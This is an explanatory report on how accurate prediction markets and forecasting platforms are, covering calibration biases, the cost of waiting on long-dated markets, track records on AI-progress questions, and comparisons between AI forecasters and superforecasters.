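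*מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026) found that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them for elections. Someone reading a forecast about a new technology therefore has reason to assume a probability slightly below the published one.

The study is reassuring about the platforms in general but doesn't help much in choosing between them, because even useless forecasts can be well calibrated (Decker 2026, *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*).

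Manifold prices seem to lean towards YES, especially in young markets. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that prices were too high by about 8 percentage points three days after markets opened, 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before resolution. One cause may be the 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved YES.

The early figures are probably too high. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week, which nobody could have identified in advance. A market on whether something will happen by a certain date usually ends early only if it happens, so the filter removed mostly YES results and made the remaining prices look too optimistic. A commenter pointed out that the filter relied on hindsight, and the author accepted the criticism. The figure of 1 point near resolution is more believable because it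 is close to the 0.9 points that Chen and colleagues measured on markets about outside events.

On Polymarket, long shots tend to be too expensive and favourites too cheap. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 markets, finds this pattern in every subject, and finds that it is stronger when resolution is further away. The thesis estimates a slope of 1.112, the number by which the log-odds of the price must be multiplied to match actual outcomes. With that correction alone, a price of 5% corresponds to a true chance of about 3.6%, and a price of 90% to about 92%. The bias is small on average, but it matters to anyone who quotes a 5% risk as a serious warning.

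### Trading volume

The evidence that busier markets are more accurate is mixed. In Asterisk, Schwarz examined 6,797 Polymarket and Kalshi markets that he considered potentially useful, 5,703 of which had resolved. Higher volume went with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but he found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, or that a few large bettors may account for most of the volume.

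A poor result for markets suits Schwarz's AI forecasting business, but Decker, who views prediction markets much more favourably, also found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate.

Simple comparisons like these can mislead, because people trade most on the questions that interest them, which may be unusually hard or easy. Decker therefore looked for markets that received extra money by luck. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of an even bet on an election. One also bets on New York's weather and the other on basketball. The winner has more money and tends to bet it on familiar subjects, so the election result determines which of those markets receives more. Decker found that this extra money did not change accuracy in the short run, because it did not change prices.

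Volume may still matter. A windfall gives existing traders more money but doesn't bring in anyone with new knowledge. Decker thinks the prospect of a large market may encourage people to build better forecasting methods, which could explain why volume mattered in Schwarz's longer markets.

Very low trading volume is a clear warning that a price may be inaccurate. In the Manifold data, prices in the least-traded markets were only slightly more accurate than assuming that each event was as likely as the average one. The first 1,000 mana of trading brought most of the improvement, and accuracy stopped improving beyond about 10,000. Nearly empty markets are therefore worth avoiding, but there is no need to prefer a huge market to a moderately busy one, except perhaps when the question runs for several months.

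### The cost of waiting

Tying up money until a market resolves also distorts the prices of distant events. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within three years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in three years is worth about 88.9 cents today (1 / 1.04³).

- A YES share has a 5% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 0.05 × 88.9 = 4.4 cents today. Buying it makes sense only below that price.
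- A NO share has a 95% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 0.95 × 88.9 = 84.5 cents. Buying NO at 84.5 cents is the same as selling YES at 15.5 cents, so betting against the event makes sense only if YES costs more than that.

If traders want a return of 4% a year and the market resolves in three years, a trader who knows that the true chance is 5% has no reason to trade at prices between 4.4 and 15.5 cents. The market could show 12% for years without anyone correcting it. This range is 11.1 cents wide whatever the event's probability, and it shrinks to 3.8 cents with one year to run. If traders want 10% a year instead, the three-year range for the 5% event stretches from 3.8 to 28.6 cents.

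For an event with a 95% chance, the same calculation gives a range from 84.5 to 95.6 cents. Waiting can therefore leave long shots too expensive and near-certainties too cheap, the pattern in the Princeton thesis. Waiting may not be the only cause, but it would explain why the bias grows with the horizon.

Paying traders interest on open positions would narrow the range, and nearly eliminate it if the rate matched what they could earn elsewhere. Polymarket has paid interest on holdings in some long-dated markets, so it is worth checking whether a particular market qualifies and at what rate.

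Manifold's loans don't solve the problem for distant events. They cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. Someone who borrows 90 mana to buy 100 NO shares at 0.90 could gain 10 mana but would pay about 30 in charges over three years. The loans make more sense for bets that resolve within weeks.

Metaculus and Good Judgment avoid this distortion because forecasters there can enter 5% without tying up any money, which is an advantage on questions that run for years.

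## How forecasters have done on AI questions

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, and people chosen for their accuracy on other subjects have underestimated it more than people who work on AI. Metaculus has the longest published record on AI questions. Its AI forecasts beat simple guessing but scored much worse than its forecasts on other subjects. There is still too little evidence to rank the four platforms on AI.

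### Metaculus's record

In 2023, *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the score was 0.207, and Metaculus rejected the claim that this was "near chance".

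Metaculus's main argument was about question difficulty. Even someone who knows the exact probability of an event should expect a score worse than 0.207 when that probability is between 30% and 70%. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated community prediction scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

A follow-up analysis, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, put the score on AI questions at 0.210. A forecaster would get the same score by assigning a 54.2% probability to the correct answer every time. Across all subjects, the community prediction scored 0.127, equivalent to assigning the correct answer about 64% every time.

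Metaculus was right that its crowd did better than chance. But the crowd in effect gave the correct answer a probability of only 54%, so a reader learns little from its forecasts, whether the cause is the crowd or the questions. Always answering 50% is also easy to beat, because someone who knows only what share of the questions will resolve YES can usually do better.

Forecasts of dates and quantities did better than forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus scored 88 of them with a measure that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off (whether the answer will be below 10, below 11 and so on). The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted answers. This was a 44% improvement, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions, but an even spread is easy to beat when a question allows a wide range of answers.

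Prize money did not produce better scores. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI Progress Tournament on Metaculus, with 111 questions and horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. AI systems did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic measures were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain that.

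These errors roughly cancelled out, so the tournament as a whole showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. A reader who wants to correct for bias therefore needs to know what kind of question it is. Some of the measures also had little to do with AI, such as one that tracked the world's top supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations.

About 70% of the final forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly across the possible answers. On a logarithmic scale where an even spread scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. When forecasters expected too much progress, they were often badly wrong. The result fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd were well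 calibrated, results would fall between those percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

These results are dated, because most of the tournament questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto also scored the track-record aggregate that Metaculus has since retired. On the 64 yes-or-no AI questions, it scored 0.182, clearly better than the community prediction's 0.207, so readers may have lost more accuracy on AI than on other subjects when Metaculus removed it.

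For Manifold and Polymarket, the closest evidence in the studies discussed earlier is the PNAS finding that forecasting platforms overestimate the chances of technology events of all kinds, not only AI. This is compatible with Prieto's results, since a crowd can expect too many product launches and too little progress on benchmarks. Good Judgment's tests against Polymarket covered interest rates and elections, so they don't show how accurate Good Judgment is on AI.

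### Superforecasters against AI experts

Good Judgment selects people for their general accuracy, so its value on AI questions depends on whether that accuracy extends to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* partly tests this with forecasts from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened on four AI questions.

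| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability, but they too mostly expected other outcomes. The four questions are closely related. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

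Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend formula. Before relying on any platform's forecast of a benchmark score, readers can compare it with the recent trend and look for the reason for any difference.

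More recent results are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

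Some of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

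Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports a view he already held, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures. Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find, because a benchmark score can pass the forecast for December in April, but nobody can say it has fallen short until December. But some misses are far too large for early scoring to explain. Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel gave lower forecasts, and AI systems reached 94% in September.

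AI experts also made large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Superforecasters do not always expect the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a LEAP question on when AI systems would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. The superforecasters' median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters may have predicted an earlier date because the question was about their own field.

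A survey by the website AI Digest had much better results. Epoch AI reviewed its 421 responses, which forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
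| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. It helped that the horizon was only about a year, and the choice of participants probably helped too. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. However, those who expected this soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

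Who answers a question can matter a great deal. On FrontierMath, which appears in both exercises, the survey respondents' forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd and most of the LEAP panel, forecasting later, gave a lower figure for a year after that date.

None of these results comes from Good Judgment's commercial service, where discussion and regular updates may correct some of the panels' errors. But the service uses the same kind of generalist forecasters, so a buyer with an AI question should ask to see its past forecasts on AI.

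### Who forecasts on each platform

If familiarity with AI helps, Manifold may have an advantage. In a March 2025 letter to investors, Manifold wrote that a "significant fraction" of its active users came from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firm Jane Street. The letter gave no number and did not separate AI companies from financial firms. Manifold's recruitment plans also gave it a reason to advertise its users' employers.

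The claim is plausible, but it shows only that such people use the site. They may bet their mana on elections or avoid questions about their own employer.

The other crowds are harder to describe. Metaculus counted 2,052 people who had forecast on its 64 yes-or-no AI questions by 2023, but that count doesn't show what they knew about AI. Good Judgment's Superforecasters have proved themselves on a wide range of subjects. Candidates must first answer at least 100 questions on the company's open site, according to Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Polymarket's traders don't have to disclose their expertise publicly.

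### How many questions a ranking would need

To rank two platforms on AI, a researcher would score both on the same questions and average the differences. Luck affects each difference. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, meaning that they typically vary by about that much from question to question. The average over n questions then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For a gap of 0.02 between the platforms to equal two standard errors,

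2 × 0.15/√n = 0.02, so √n = 15 and n = 225.

A gap of 0.02 is realistic, since the gaps in the matched tests of Metaculus against Manifold and of Good Judgment against Polymarket were about that size. Even 225 questions would be a bare minimum, because if the true gap were exactly 0.02, the measured gap would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 450 questions.

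The questions must also be independent, and AI questions often aren't. One strong new model can determine the leader of a ranking, the top score on three benchmarks and the date of a milestone. If questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs three times as many questions, 675 instead of 225.

Metaculus had 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions in 2023, and the 2022 tournament had four AI benchmark results. Even fewer questions can be compared across platforms, because few events appear on more than one. In small samples, a less accurate forecaster can easily score better than a more accurate one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose answers contain a good deal of random error would beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50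 questions.

### AI forecasters as an alternative

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled humans on general subjects. In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

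The professionals' lead over the bots fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so a modest human advantage was still possible. The choice of bot matters too. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

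Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, where rankings can make them look better than they are. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. Among only those who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it ranked 33rd of 54, below the middle. Specialised bots did better. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, including first. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but he likens the Cup results to exhibition matches.

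The other main test is ForecastBench. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms including Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

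Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised several objections:

- **An old baseline.** The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024. They worked largely alone and barely updated, whereas Good Judgment's commercial forecasters work in teams.
- **Different questions.** Hatch adds that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters answered no questions in common.
- **Copying.** Participants could see the market price for questions from forecasting platforms, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

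Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its first objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested the other two objections. Adjusting for the superforecasters' different mix of easy and hard market questions barely changed their score, so that objection seems weak. The concern that entries may have copied the market price is more serious. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but the superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their small lead over the market comes from only 57 questions.

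Dominus also compared the benchmark's basic models with and without access to the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best commercial systems can search for evidence, so they should do better without the price than these models did. But their forecasts may still partly repeat the price, so someone who checks a Polymarket price against an AI forecaster should ask whether the system has seen it.

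In its reply, Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's professionals as beating AI "by a large margin", but the 2026 FutureEval results no longer support that claim. It reasonably calls for a direct contest on the same questions, at the same time and under the same rules.

Forecasters with good general results, whether human or AI, may not do as well on AI questions. Alexander considers AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, although some experts he consulted disagree. He writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.
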